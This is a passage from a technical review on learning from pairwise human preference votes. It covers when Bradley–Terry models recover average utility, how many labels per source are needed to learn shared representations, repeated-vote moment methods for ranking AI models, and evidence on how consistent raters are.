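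Votes between similar answers show why this is possible under the Bradley–Terry model. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero, so an answer's share of the votes is about one half plus a quarter of the average log-odds. Suppose voters in the 85/15 population compare two answers that differ in the same features as A and B, but only a tenth as much. The log-odds are then −0.05 and +0.4, and the answer on A's side wins 50.4% of the votes. In the uniform population, it wins 49.7%. The votes now distinguish the two populations, and the majority agrees with the average preference in both. Comparing the results for the two pairs also shows that the 85/15 population is asymmetric, because in a symmetric population the same side would win both times.

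This requires many more votes. Distinguishing 50.4% from an even split by two standard errors takes about 57,000 votes, compared with about 1,000 for the original 46.8%. The calculation also assumes that people respond to tiny differences exactly as the Bradley–Terry curve predicts. Real voters may not notice such differences, or may base their choice on a detail the features leave out.

### When mixed votes fit one Bradley–Terry model

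If a single Bradley–Terry model accurately predicted the votes of a mixed population, its scores might be close to the average utilities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out when such a model fits. It always fits if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected answers are statistically independent, meaning that knowing which answer won doesn't help predict which one lost. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often it is chosen to how often it is rejected. Conversely, any win rates that fit the model could have come from data of this kind.

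When no Bradley–Terry model fits the true win rates, standard training finds the one whose predictions are closest to them, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when a Bradley–Terry model fitted and 6.6 when none did.

A good fit shows only that the model predicts votes well. In the 85/15 example, one Bradley–Terry model fits the votes perfectly and ranks B higher. In the worst-case population of Gölz and colleagues, a model that scores all options equally also fits the votes perfectly, although one option has 2.5 times the average utility of the rest.

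A bad fit does not prove that people disagree. Developers often generate several answers, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that such data generally violate the model even if everyone shares one ranking, because the chosen and rejected answers come from the same set.

### Whether average utility is the right goal

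Shirali and colleagues defend average utility partly on technical grounds. Comparisons reveal only the differences between a person's utilities, so raising all of them by the same amount changes no votes. It could, however, change the choice made by a rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice.

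Even an equally weighted average requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences. The Bradley–Terry model with one β for everyone measures strength by consistency, so a person who chooses A 98% of the time counts as caring much more than one who chooses it 60% of the time. But people can be consistent about things that hardly matter to them, such as always picking the answer without a spelling mistake. If the 15% in the example are like this, A's higher average is an artefact of the model, and choosing B may be reasonable.

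Shirali and colleagues themselves call the choice of goal a social and policy question. A policymaker may want to give more weight to disadvantaged people. Where it is doubtful that people have stable utilities, the goal could be defined by the probabilities of their choices instead. One vote per person is enough to learn how often a random voter would choose one answer over another. If the goal is to win such votes, B is the correct choice in both populations of the first example.

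Goals that take inequality into account need more information than average utility does. Ge and colleagues prove that, even when utilities are weighted sums of known features, one comparison per voter cannot reveal how widely voters' utilities are spread. Two comparisons per voter are enough, as is one comparison if the voter also rates how strong the preference is.

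## How much the total must grow when each source supplies less

Above the minimum number of labels, a learner can make up for fewer labels per source by finding more sources, but the pooling view and the minimum-number view imply different increases in the total, N. The bounds for pooling depend mostly on N, which suggests that the total need not grow. In the noiseless guarantee of Aliakbarpour and colleagues, by contrast, using four labels per source instead of 46 raised the total 46-fold. Later work on linear regression and yes-or-no labels puts the increase between the two. The total grows by a factor of about k/n if the sources use all k shared directions about equally, and by much more for a direction that few sources use.

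### The weakest shared direction

Let wₜ = Bᵀθₜ be the full list of d weights that source t places on an input. These lists all lie in one k-dimensional subspace, and learning the shared representation means finding that subspace. Cai and colleagues define the error ε as the sine of the largest angle between the true subspace and the estimated one. It is 0 when the subspaces coincide and 1 when the estimate completely misses any direction in the true subspace. At ε = 0.1 the angle is about 6 degrees. In linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, an error of this size reduces the variance explained by a new source's weights by at most 1%.

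Since the largest angle counts, the error depends on the direction that is hardest to find. Let λ be the average squared weight that sources place on the direction they use least, which is the quantity called ν in the discussion of the moment method. Formally, it is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the average of wₜwₜᵀ over the sources. If no wₜ is longer than 1, the k eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so λ is at most 1/k. It reaches 1/k when sources use all k directions equally. The error is then of order

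√(d/(λnT)) + √(d/(λ²n²T))

*Subspace Recovery from Heterogeneous Data with Non-isotropic Noise* (Duchi, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) proved a rate of this form for sources that supply noisy copies of their own averages. *Learning with Shared Representations* (Niu, Su and colleagues, 2024) obtained it, up to logarithmic factors, for linear regression with well-spread sources. Tian, Gu and Feng (2025) studied sources whose representations are similar but not identical, also with well-spread weights. Cai and colleagues extended the rate to unevenly spread sources and to yes-or-no labels.

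### Where the two terms come from

Cai and colleagues explain the two terms with a simpler problem, in which each source supplies one noisy copy of its weights:

zₜ = wₜ + σeₜ

Here eₜ is a list of d independent standard normal numbers. An estimate of wₜ from n labels typically has variance of about 1/n in each coordinate, so σ² corresponds to 1/n. The learner averages zₜzₜᵀ over all sources and takes the k directions in which the average is largest. This average has three parts: the average of wₜwₜᵀ, which is the signal; products of weights and noise; and products of noise with noise. The third part has expected value σ²I, which adds the same amount in every direction and so doesn't change which directions are largest. The errors come from random fluctuations in the second and third parts.

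Let u be the weakest shared direction and v a direction outside the subspace. The estimate tilts from u toward v if the parts of zₜ along u and v happen to be correlated across sources. Along u, the weights have a typical size of √λ and the noise has size σ. Along v there is only noise. The chance correlation between weights and noise is therefore about σ√(λ/T), and the one between noise and noise is about σ²/√T. There are roughly d directions like v, so the combined tilt is √d times as large. Dividing by λ, the strength of the signal along u, gives

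σ√(d/(λT)) and σ²√(d/(λ²T))

With σ² = 1/n, these are the two terms of the rate. The second is 1/√(nλ) times the first, so they change places at nλ = 1. The total number of labels needed for an error of ε is then of order

N = d/(λε²) when nλ is above 1

N = d/(λ²nε²) when nλ is below 1

In the first case, only the total number of labels matters, as in the pooling view. In the second, halving n doubles the total required and quadruples the number of sources. This makes sense if the evidence about u comes from pairs of labels from the same source. A source with n labels supplies n(n − 1)/2 such pairs, so N labels contain N(n − 1)/2, and spreading the same N labels over more sources leaves fewer pairs.

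### The price for well-spread sources

For λ = 1/k, the total is dk/ε² if n is at least k, and k/n times that if n is smaller. The numbers below are for d = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, with constants left out.

| Labels per source (n) | Sources (T) | Total labels (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 400,000 | 2 million |
| 2 | 2.5 million | 5 million |

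Reducing n from ten to two raises the total fivefold. The moment method of Tripuraneni and colleagues, which does not use the source of each label, needs on the order of dk²/ε², or ten million labels, for any n.

Niu and colleagues use this information to reduce the number of labels needed. They multiply each input by its label, split each source's products into two halves and average each half. They then multiply each source's two averages together, sum the results over all sources and take the k strongest directions. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels in expectation. Averaging within each source also leaves only T noisy terms to sum, compared with N in the moment method.

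Niu and colleagues advise a manager with a fixed budget of labels to prefer "elephant" clients, who have plenty of data, to many "squirrels" with very little. For estimating a mean, one label from each source was best. For learning a shared k-dimensional subspace, any number of labels per source from about k upward is best, as long as there are still enough sources to cover all k directions.

The new rate also means that pooling can help sources that have more labels of their own. With a million training labels and k = 10, the earlier bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues guaranteed a clear gain only for new sources with far fewer than N/k², or 10,000, labels. Under the new rate, that limit rises to N/k, or 100,000, if n is at least k.

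Sources need not all supply the same number of labels. In the analysis of Niu and colleagues, n becomes the average number of labels per source, and well-spread sources stay well spread if none supplies more than about √(T/k) times that average. In the Arena log, which has 3.7 votes per identifier, this limit is about 800 votes per identifier for k = 10. With d = 4,096, the two terms of the rate are 0.15 and 0.25, so the second is already the larger.

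These numbers show how the total grows with n, but they underestimate how many votes are needed. A vote carries less information than a real-valued label because the logistic curve's slope is at most one quarter. If inputs are normally distributed and every wₜ has length 1, a rough calculation puts the transition at about 6k labels per source instead of k, or 60 instead of 10 when k = 10. With two votes per person, the total in the example then rises from 5 million to about 170 million. Stronger preferences would lower that total. The bound of Niu and colleagues also includes a factor of log³(d + N), which is about 3,700 for five million labels, so it guarantees nothing at that size.

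### What the proofs cover

Cai and colleagues need different conditions to prove that their methods attain the rate and that no method can do better.

| Type of label | Inputs | Labels per source for the method | Labels per source for the lower limit | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-valued, linear | No direction nearly absent from any source's inputs | At least d | Order d | Up to constants |
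| Yes or no | Standard normal | At least 2 for the Bradley–Terry curve | Order k | Up to constants |
| Real-valued, nonlinear with added noise | Standard normal | At least a constant that depends on the curve | Order k | Up to logarithms |

The lower limits also require that T not be exponentially large in n (or in √n for the third type).

For well-spread sources, these conditions exclude most of the range where the second term matters. In linear regression with n at least d, nλ is at least d/k, which is far above 1. With yes-or-no labels, the second term dominates when n is below k, but the lower limit holds only when n is at least a constant times k. Two votes per person are therefore enough if the total is the larger one, up to constants, but Cai and colleagues do not show that the larger total is necessary. Niu and colleagues' lower limit for linear regression does cover n below k, and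 their method needs only two labels per source.

When labels are yes-or-no, the learner multiplies each input by its label (1 for yes, 0 for no) and averages the results within each source. If the inputs are standard normal, the expected value of this average points in the same direction as wₜ, whatever the shape of the curve. The learner then finds the k-dimensional subspace closest to these averages. For a symmetric curve such as Bradley–Terry, the difference in strength between shared directions and all others is proportional to 1 − 1/n. This difference vanishes at n = 1, which agrees with the earlier calculation that single yes-or-no labels from a symmetric population carry no information about B.

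To prove that the second term is unavoidable, Cai and colleagues construct a population in which every source gives the weakest direction a weight of the same small size but random sign. For example, half the voters might like long answers and half dislike them. Because the signs cancel on average, each source's labels help to distinguish two candidate directions only in proportion to (nλ)² rather than nλ, which is ten times smaller when nλ is 0.1.

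### Whitening

In linear regression, Cai and colleagues start by fitting each source separately with ordinary least squares, so they need at least d labels from each. If two features tend to occur together in a source's data, the errors in their estimated weights are correlated. These correlations can tilt the estimated subspace, and adding sources does not correct the tilt if all of them share it.

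Their example has two features, of which only the first affects the labels. Every source has the same weight on it, equal to the typical error of a single fit, and the errors in the two weights have correlation c. The average of the products of the fitted weights then approaches a multiple of

[2 c; c 1]

The matrix entry 2 is half signal and half noise, and the other three entries are all noise. The matrix's strongest direction is at an angle of ½ arctan(2c) to the true direction. For c = 0.5, the angle is 22.5 degrees, which is an error of 0.38 even with infinitely many sources.

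Whitening removes this bias. The learner can use the inputs alone to calculate a matrix S that describes the average shape of the noise. It multiplies every fitted list of weights by S^(−1/2), which makes the average noise equal in all directions. It then finds the k strongest directions and multiplies them by S^(1/2) to undo the change. In a simulation with 20 features and 40 labels per source, Cai and colleagues increased the number of sources from 200 to 204,800. The error levelled off at about 0.20 without whitening and fell to 0.005 with it.

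The method of Niu and colleagues doesn't fit each source separately, so it can work with two labels per source. But Cai and colleagues point out that it estimates the subspace spanned by the vectors Γₜwₜ, where Γₜ is the covariance matrix of source t's inputs. If these matrices differ between sources, that subspace need not contain the wₜ, and predicting from it can discard features that matter. Γₜ probably differs between Arena voters, since they write their own prompts. Two labels per source are therefore enough to find the subspace of the wₜ only when the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, or when the learner can correct for their covariance.

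### Directions that few sources use

Cai and colleagues give an example of a rare direction, with λ = 1/T, in which T − 1 sources use only one feature and the last source uses only another. The earlier upper bound gives an error of order √(dT/n), which grows with every added source. The new rate is √(d/n) as long as T is at most n. This is about what the last source could achieve from its own n labels, so the other sources neither help nor hinder learning its feature. When T exceeds n, the rate becomes √(dT/n²), so the error at T = 4n is twice the error at T = n.

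The same calculation applies to a minority of any size. Suppose that 1% of people care only about humour and nobody else cares about it, so that λ = 0.01. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the learner needs ten million labels if each person supplies 100, 100 million if each supplies ten, and 500 million if each supplies two. Going from 100 labels per person to two therefore multiplies the total by 50, compared with five for the well-spread population. At ten labels per person, the total is no longer just an upper bound, because for yes-or-no labels the lower limit covers n of order k even when λ is much smaller than 1/k.

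Below the transition, the total grows as 1/λ², so recruiting more people who use the rare feature reduces it sharply. If they made up 10% of the sample instead of 1%, the total at two labels per person would fall from 500 million to five million. Adding people who use only the common features does not reduce the error in the rare direction.

The lower limit applies to the hardest population with a given λ, in which every source uses the rare direction slightly. If a few sources instead use it strongly and supply many labels, a learner could first look for sources that fit the common pattern poorly and then study those. With only two or three labels per source, the learner couldn't distinguish a poor fit from noise.

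Cai and colleagues tested the rate on simulated linear regression with k = 2. In the example with one unusual source, they used 20 features and 400 labels per source and increased T from 50 to 1,600. They scaled the curves for the earlier bound and the new rate to match the first point. The error grew much more slowly than the earlier bound and followed the new rate more closely. In a second experiment, with 50,000 sources and 1,000 labels per source, they varied λ so that nλ ranged from 0.01 to 100. Under the new rate, the error should fall as λ^(−1) below the transition and as λ^(−0.5) above it. The fitted exponents were −0.91 and −0.54.

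A third experiment used yes-or-no labels from 4,000 sources. Strengthening the stronger of the two directions reduced the error at first but then hardly changed it. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.03 reduced the error substantially. All of these simulations had at least 40 labels per source, so they support the transition but do not test it when each source supplies only a handful.

### One real-valued label per source

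With only one real-valued label per source, a learner cannot estimate any source's k weights, but it may still find the subspace that the sources share. Even and Massoulié (2025) study this case in *Meta-learning of shared linear representations beyond well-specified linear regression*, for linear regression without noise, with normally distributed inputs and weight vectors of equal length, say 1. Their learner looks for a k-dimensional subspace in which every source has a weight vector of length at most 1 that fits its label exactly.

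Without the limit on the weights' length, almost any subspace would fit every source, because one label gives only one equation for k weights. In a candidate subspace with representation B̂, the shortest weights that fit a label y at input x have length |y|/|B̂x|, so a source rules out the candidate only if |y| is larger than |B̂x|. But |y| is typically about 1, while |B̂x| is about √k. For a candidate at right angles to the true subspace, the chance that a random source rules it out is 29% for k = 2, 1% for k = 10 and 0.02% for k = 20.

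This chance falls exponentially as k grows, so the number of sources must rise exponentially. Even and Massoulié prove that if T is below a certain exponential function of k, then with probability 7/8 some subspace at right angles to the true one fits every label. They also show that for well-spread sources, enough sources do determine the subspace. The sufficient number is of order

d ln(d) × e^(ck/ε²)

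where c is a constant and ε² is here the average squared error over the k directions. The exponential growth with k is thus unavoidable for this method, but the dependence on ε may come from the proof. The same argument works for more than one label per source, as long as n stays below k by a fixed proportion.

The exponential growth is a property of the fitting method, not of the data, so it does not contradict the polynomial rate. Even and Massoulié note that when n = 1, the moment method needs only that T be much larger than dk². Every source gives the moment method a little evidence, whereas only the rare source that rules out a candidate helps the fitting method. For d = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the moment method needs about ten million sources with one label each. The second term of the rate gives the same number at n = 1, and Niu and colleagues observe that the moment method already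 matches their lower limit there.

Even and Massoulié study the fitting method because it also works for other kinds of labels and losses, including the logistic loss for yes-or-no labels, while the moment method relies on the linear model. When n is well above k, the fitting method needs only on the order of dk labels in total, up to logarithmic factors, under fairly general conditions. However, finding the best-fitting subspace may take too much computation to be practical. An efficiently solvable version needs more than about √(dk) labels per source, or 100 in the example. If the sources fall into k groups and all sources in a group have the same weights, the fitting method needs only on the order of log k labels per source, because the only information specific to a source is which group it belongs to.

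Whether the moment method succeeds at n = 1 also depends on the noise. Suppose that each source's weights are the same direction u multiplied by a standard normal random number, so that θₜ · Bx has variance (u · x)². Suppose also that the noise at x is normal with variance |x|² − (u · x)², which makes labels noisier on inputs less aligned with u. The two variances add up to |x|², so a single label has the same distribution whatever u is, and u cannot be learned from one label per source, even with infinitely many sources.

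Duchi and colleagues show that a second label from each source is enough to solve this problem. They multiply each input by its label, multiply together pairs of these results from the same source, and average the products. If the noise in the two labels is independent and has mean zero, it cancels in expectation, no matter how its variance depends on the inputs. For the simpler problem of noisy averages, they also prove that irregular noise raises the error by at most a constant factor once each source supplies two observations.

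## Whether a few linked judgments per person are enough

If the same person answers the same question several times, the answers show how firm that person's preference is. In the earlier example, 85% of people choose A 37.8% of the time and 15% choose it 98.2% of the time. One vote per person cannot distinguish this population from a uniform one in which everyone chooses A 46.8% of the time. Suppose instead that everyone compares A and B twice and that each person's two answers are independent. In the 85/15 population, 26.6% of people pick A twice, compared with 21.9% in the uniform population. With two votes each, about 350 people are enough to tell the two populations apart by two standard errors.

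But a third population produces the same pairs of votes as the 85/15 one. Half of its people choose A 68.4% of the time, the other half choose A 25.2% of the time, and B has the higher average utility.

| Population | Average log-odds of choosing A | A in one vote | A in both of two | A in all of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85/15 | +0.175 | 46.8% | 26.6% | 18.8% |
| 50/50 | −0.157 | 46.8% | 26.6% | 16.8% |
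| Uniform | −0.127 | 46.8% | 21.9% | 10.3% |

So two votes per person cannot show which option is better on average, however many people vote. With three votes each, about 1,600 people are enough to tell the first two populations apart, but other populations would still produce the same distribution of votes as the 85/15 one.

### The moment principle

Let p be a person's chance of choosing A. The probability that n independent votes from this person form a particular sequence with w choices of A is pʷ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʷ, a polynomial in p of degree n. Its average over the population therefore depends only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, which are the first n moments of the distribution of p. The share of people who choose A in all of their first k votes estimates the k-th moment, for any k up to n. So from n independent votes per person, we can learn the first n moments and nothing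 more. Recruiting more people makes the estimates of these moments more precise but does not let us learn any others.

F. M. Lord studied the same problem in the 1960s for psychological tests, where many people each answer a few questions and the researcher wants to know how ability varies among them. The obvious method, treating each person's share of A votes as their true probability of choosing A, can exaggerate how much people differ. With three votes each, a population in which everyone is indifferent would seem to contain 12.5% who always choose A and 12.5% who never do.

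Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, compare methods by the average distance that one would have to shift people's probabilities to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. With T people, the obvious method has an error of order 1/√n + 1/√T, so for small n it hardly improves as more people vote. Tian, Kong and Valiant showed in 2017 that a distribution chosen to match the first n observed moments has an error of order

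1/n + 2ⁿ n √(ln n / T)

The second term comes from sampling error in the higher moments. For a million people, ignoring constants, it is about 0.2 at n = 5 but 15 at n = 10, so this method works only when n is small compared with ln T. They also proved that no method can guarantee an error below 1/(4n), however large T is. With three votes per person, the estimated probabilities may therefore be off by more than 8 percentage points on average.

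Vinayak and colleagues instead choose the distribution that makes the observed vote counts most likely. The error is also of order 1/n when n is at most of order ln T, and it is of order 1/√(n ln T) for larger n, up to just below T^(2/9). Both rates are the best possible. For a million people, the second rate is lower than 1/√n by a factor of about 3.7, but its proven range, ignoring constants, is only about 14 to 21 votes per person. The researchers believe the range extends to nearly T^(2/3), which would be 10,000 votes.

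Assuming that opinions vary smoothly across the population can improve these rates. *Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters* (Lee and Kennedy, 2026) studies how well one can estimate the density of p at a single point, which is the relative number of people with a given chance of choosing A. When n is at most ln T, the best possible error is of order n⁻ˢ, where s measures how smooth the density is. If s = 2, going from three votes to ten reduces this error about elevenfold, but some smooth populations that differ by this amount still produce exactly the same distribution of votes. Once n reaches T^(2/(2s+1)), which is about 250 votes for s = 2 and a million people, further votes from the same people do not improve the rate. Between these two limits, the error depends on both n and T. The 85/15 population violates the smoothness assumption because it consists of two sharply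 separate groups.

Lee and Kennedy also allow people to give different numbers of votes. Their result then depends on how many people contribute to each moment, since only those with at least k votes provide information about the k-th moment.

### How many repeats a ranking needs

To rank options by average utility, a learner needs only the average of the log-odds, not the whole distribution of p. Aiyer and Shao determine how many repeats this takes when each source is one person with one task, who compares the same two AI models n times. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that β is known and the same for everyone, but they let people's utilities differ in any way. They prove that the number of repeats each source must supply is of order log(1/Δ), whatever the method, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models. If n is large enough, some finite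 number of sources gives the correct ranking with high probability, but adding sources cannot make up for too few repeats.

A few votes per visitor may not meet this requirement. In the Chatbot Arena data from January 2024, visitors averaged fewer than three votes each, usually on different prompts and different pairs of models, so most of these votes are not repeats in this sense.

Many statisticians would start by estimating each person's utility difference separately and then averaging the estimates. Aiyer and Shao show that this can require on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. For Δ = 0.01, 1/Δ² is 10,000, while the natural logarithm of 1/Δ is 4.6. The method needs so many repeats because it keeps every estimate between −1 and 1, the range of the true differences. If a person's true difference is 1, chance can push the estimate down but not up. A person's observed share of votes typically varies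 by about 1/√n, so the average estimate for such people is too low by a similar amount. Adding people does not correct this, because the estimates for all those with extreme preferences have the same bias.

Suppose that β = 1 and everyone votes four times. A is better by 1 for 35% of people, and B is better by 0.5 for the other 65%, so A is better by 0.025 on average. The separate estimates average 0.64 instead of 1 in the first group and −0.36 instead of −0.5 in the second. Their overall average is −0.009, which wrongly ranks B first. A simple majority would rank A first, since A wins 50.1% of all votes.

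### Estimating log-odds without bias

The better methods use a series for the log-odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ)/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The term pᵏ is the chance that A wins the first k votes, and (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that B does. A learner can therefore use n votes to estimate each of the first n terms without first estimating p.

One of Aiyer and Shao's methods gives a person who chose A in w of n votes the score H(w) − H(n − w), where H(w) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/w and H(0) = 0. With three votes, the possible scores are −1.83, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.83. The expected score is exactly the sum of the first n terms of the series, so the bias comes only from the remaining terms and shrinks exponentially as n grows. In the population above, the average score with four votes per person is +0.010, which puts A first.

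Another method keeps the separate estimates but replaces each with a value from a table. The values are computed so that their expected average is close to the true difference, whatever that difference is. This method also needs only order log(1/Δ) repeats, but the number of people must grow faster than the first method's 1/Δ².

The third method asks most people for only a few votes. For each person, it draws a random number K, collects K votes and uses the first K terms of the series. Since few people reach the later terms, it divides each term by the chance of reaching it, which makes the expected total correct. Aiyer and Shao cap K at order log(1/Δ), but the average number of votes per person stays constant as Δ shrinks. The researchers must draw K in advance, because if voters decided when to stop, those who cared more might stay longer and bias the result.

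A constant number of votes can still be large. In a version without a maximum, the average number of votes must exceed 1 + e^β, which is 3.7 for β = 1 but 149 for β = 5. The first method needs about nine votes per person for β = 1, and about 270 for β = 5, before the proven limit on the bias falls below 0.035, the gap in the 85/15 example.

The example, with β = 5, is easier than this worst case. The average score is still slightly negative with eleven votes per person and becomes positive with twelve, but it is then so close to zero that the learner needs well over 100,000 people to be confident of the sign. When strong preferences make people almost perfectly consistent, measuring the strength of those preferences takes many repeats.

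### Why no method can use fewer

Aiyer and Shao prove their lower limit by constructing two populations with the same first n moments and opposite rankings, as in the 85/15 and 50/50 example. Such populations exist because the log-odds are not a polynomial in p. The largest gap that they can hide equals the error of the best approximation to the log-odds (divided by β) by a polynomial of degree n. This error is at least

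2 tanh(β/4)ᵏ / (βk), where k is the smallest odd number above n

The table shows this limit. For average differences up to at least the stated size, no method can guarantee the correct order.

| Votes per person | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.0098 | 0.081 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.00035 | 0.035 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.000015 | 0.018 |
| 11 or 12 | less than 10⁻⁸ | 0.0036 |

The true limits may be higher. For example, with one vote per person and β = 5, the votes can split evenly when one option is better by 0.21 on average.

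A second vote per person does not improve the worst case. The log-odds are an odd function of p − ½, so the best approximation uses only odd powers of p − ½, and adding a squared term does not help. Two votes per person show how much people differ, but not whether those with strong preferences mostly favor A or B. The third moment is the first to contain information about this.

### Experiments with repeated comparisons

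Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on artificial populations with β = 1 and five models. In the most varied population, about a third of people strongly preferred one of two close competitors and the rest moderately preferred the other. For each method, they found the smallest number of repeats on a preset list that gives the correct ranking when the number of people is unlimited.

| Gap Δ | Averaging separate estimates | Table of corrected values | Scores from the series | Random number of repeats: maximum (average) |
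|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 (1) |
| 0.015 | 512 | 12 | 4 | 4 (1.8) |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 16 | 8 | 8 (2.1) |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 16 | 12 | 12 (2.2) |

One vote was enough for gaps of 0.02 or more. It was also enough at a gap of 0.015 in less varied populations, where up to 70% of people belonged to the two opposing groups and the rest hardly distinguished between the competitors.

For a more realistic test, the researchers grouped Arena prompts into 30 clusters and estimated the strength of five language models in each. They then rescaled the results so that adjacent models differed by 0.005 in average utility. With the actual mix of prompts, one vote per source was again enough. Repeats became necessary only when they shifted the mix almost all the way to one designed to make averaging separate estimates fail. With that shifted mix, averaging needed 96 repeats and the series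 method needed four.

These results suggest that single votes may often rank models correctly in practice. However, the preferences varied only between clusters of prompts, so the experiment did not measure how much people disagree about the same prompt. It also used β = 1, at which single votes distort average utility only a little.

A small gap also requires many sources. With the difficult mix of prompts and 32 votes from each source, the series method found the correct ranking in 60% of simulations with 100,000 sources and in 99.95% with a million. A million sources would supply 32 million votes, more than ten times the 3 million that *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports for the Arena. Averaging separate estimates found the correct ranking in 3% of simulations with 100,000 sources and in none with a million, because the additional data reduced the noise in the average but not its bias toward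 the wrong ranking.

### An approximate correction from pairs of judgments

Two judgments per person are enough for the approximate correction that Shirali and colleagues propose. It requires an estimate of V, the variance of the log-odds across people, and uses the formula

share of votes ≈ σ(average log-odds) + ½ σ″(average log-odds) × V

Here σ is the logistic curve and σ″ is its second derivative. The variance of p is the chance that the same person picks A twice, minus the square of A's share of the votes. In the 85/15 population, this is 26.6% − 21.9% = 4.7%. Dividing the variance by the square of the curve's slope gives an estimate of V.

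The correction changes the estimated average log-odds from −0.127 to −0.157 in both the 85/15 and 50/50 populations, because it uses only the first two moments, which are the same in both populations. The new estimate is correct to three decimals for the 50/50 population, but for the 85/15 population it is further from the true value of +0.175 than the original estimate. The correction therefore works best when preferences do not vary too widely and the strongest ones are not concentrated on one side.

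This approach doesn't require anyone to answer the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of judgments that the same person made about different questions, so that it predicts how likely a person is to choose the second answer to both. They then enter the same question as both members of the pair to estimate the chance that a person would make the same choice twice. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the model generalizes from pairs of different questions to pairs of identical ones.

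They tested the correction in a small simulation with three equally common types of people, each preferring different answers. DPO chose a compromise with lower average utility than answers further to either side. The corrected version favoured the better answers, and making the correction stronger than the theory specifies brought the result closer to the optimum.

### Learning only from unanimous votes

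If the learner knows each person's type and gets one vote from every type on each pair of answers, it can find the policy with the highest average utility without first fitting separate scores. Shirali and colleagues do this by using only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose three equally common types have log-odds of +4, −1.5 and −1.5 of choosing A. The average is +0.33, but A wins only 44.9% of the votes. All three types choose A in 3.3% of cases and B in 1.2%, so A wins 73% of the unanimous votes. The log-odds that a unanimous vote is for A are 1, which is the sum of the three types' log-odds, so dividing by three gives their average.

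In this example, the method discards more than 95% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss function that trains a model directly on such votes must ignore every pair on which the types disagree if it is to lead to the best policy with unlimited data. The theorem assumes that the loss depends on the prompt and answers only through the probabilities that the new and original models give them. Developers can avoid discarding these pairs by fitting a separate scoring model for each type, averaging the scores and using the averages to relabel the data, but they then have to train and store several models.

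A language-model experiment tested the loss function for unanimous votes, not the correction from pairs. The researchers simulated three types of rater, who preferred short, medium-length and long text, and relabeled a dataset of chatbot conversations with their votes. They then trained Llama-3-8B, an open language model, either on a vote from one random type per pair or on unanimous votes. With unanimous votes, agreement with the true average utility rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for scoring models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for models trained with DPO. These gains don't account for the data that would be lost by discarding split votes, because the researchers drew new simulated votes for each pair until all three types agreed. Real raters would have to answer the same questions many times to produce such a dataset.

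### When people repeat their earlier answers

The results on repeated votes assume that a person's answers to the same question are independent, given that person's p. But people may remember their first answer and give it again. Suppose that everyone in the uniform population repeats the earlier answer 19% of the time and otherwise decides afresh. They then choose A twice in 26.6% of cases, the same rate as in the 85/15 population with independent answers. A learner that assumes independence would wrongly detect disagreement between people. If people always repeated their first answer, further votes would add no information.

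Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for Nash learning holds for any number of comparisons per person and any correlation between one person's answers, including perfect repetition. Their lower limit on distortion applies to every method when each person votes once. With more votes per person, it applies only to methods that have at most a 1/m chance of choosing an option that loses the majority vote against every other option, where m is the number of options. RLHF and Nash learning both satisfy this condition.

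In the proof, the best option loses every such vote by a small margin. Methods that satisfy the condition hardly ever choose it, however much they learn about individuals. The theorem leaves open whether another method could find it by using how each person's answers relate to one another. Similarly, in the 85/15 example, A has the higher average utility but loses the majority vote. Repeated votes can help a learner maximize average utility only if the learner is allowed to overrule the majority.

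### How consistent raters are

There is little evidence on how often people make the same choice when they compare the same AI answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that use personal information about their users, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

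This shows that people do not always repeat their answers after three days, and the direction of the difference fits the Bradley–Terry assumption that people choose more consistently when they care more. If answers were independent and all preferences equally strong, 68% agreement would mean that people choose their preferred answer 80% of the time. But weaker preferences combined with some memory of the first answer could also produce 68% agreement, as could strong preferences that changed over the three days. With 75 comparisons, the standard error of the overall figure is at least 5 percentage points.

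People may be more consistent on less subjective questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then later rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. They gave the same rating for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, for form in 18 and for meaning in 19. However, they were judging similarity rather than preference, and the sample is even smaller.

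Low consistency can also mean that a rater has no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats agreement near 50% on repeated questions as a sign of this. It recommends showing the same answers in the opposite order to detect raters who are not doing the task properly. If the order never changed, a rater who always clicks on the left answer would seem perfectly consistent, and the methods above would count that rater's preferences as extremely strong.

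Researchers could check for memory effects by varying the delay between repeats. If agreement is much higher after ten minutes than after a week, people are probably remembering their answers, or their preferences are changing. In these two consistency tests, no one answered a question more than twice, but the methods for ranking by average utility may need a dozen independent answers from the same person.

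## Whether to estimate a separate parameter for every source

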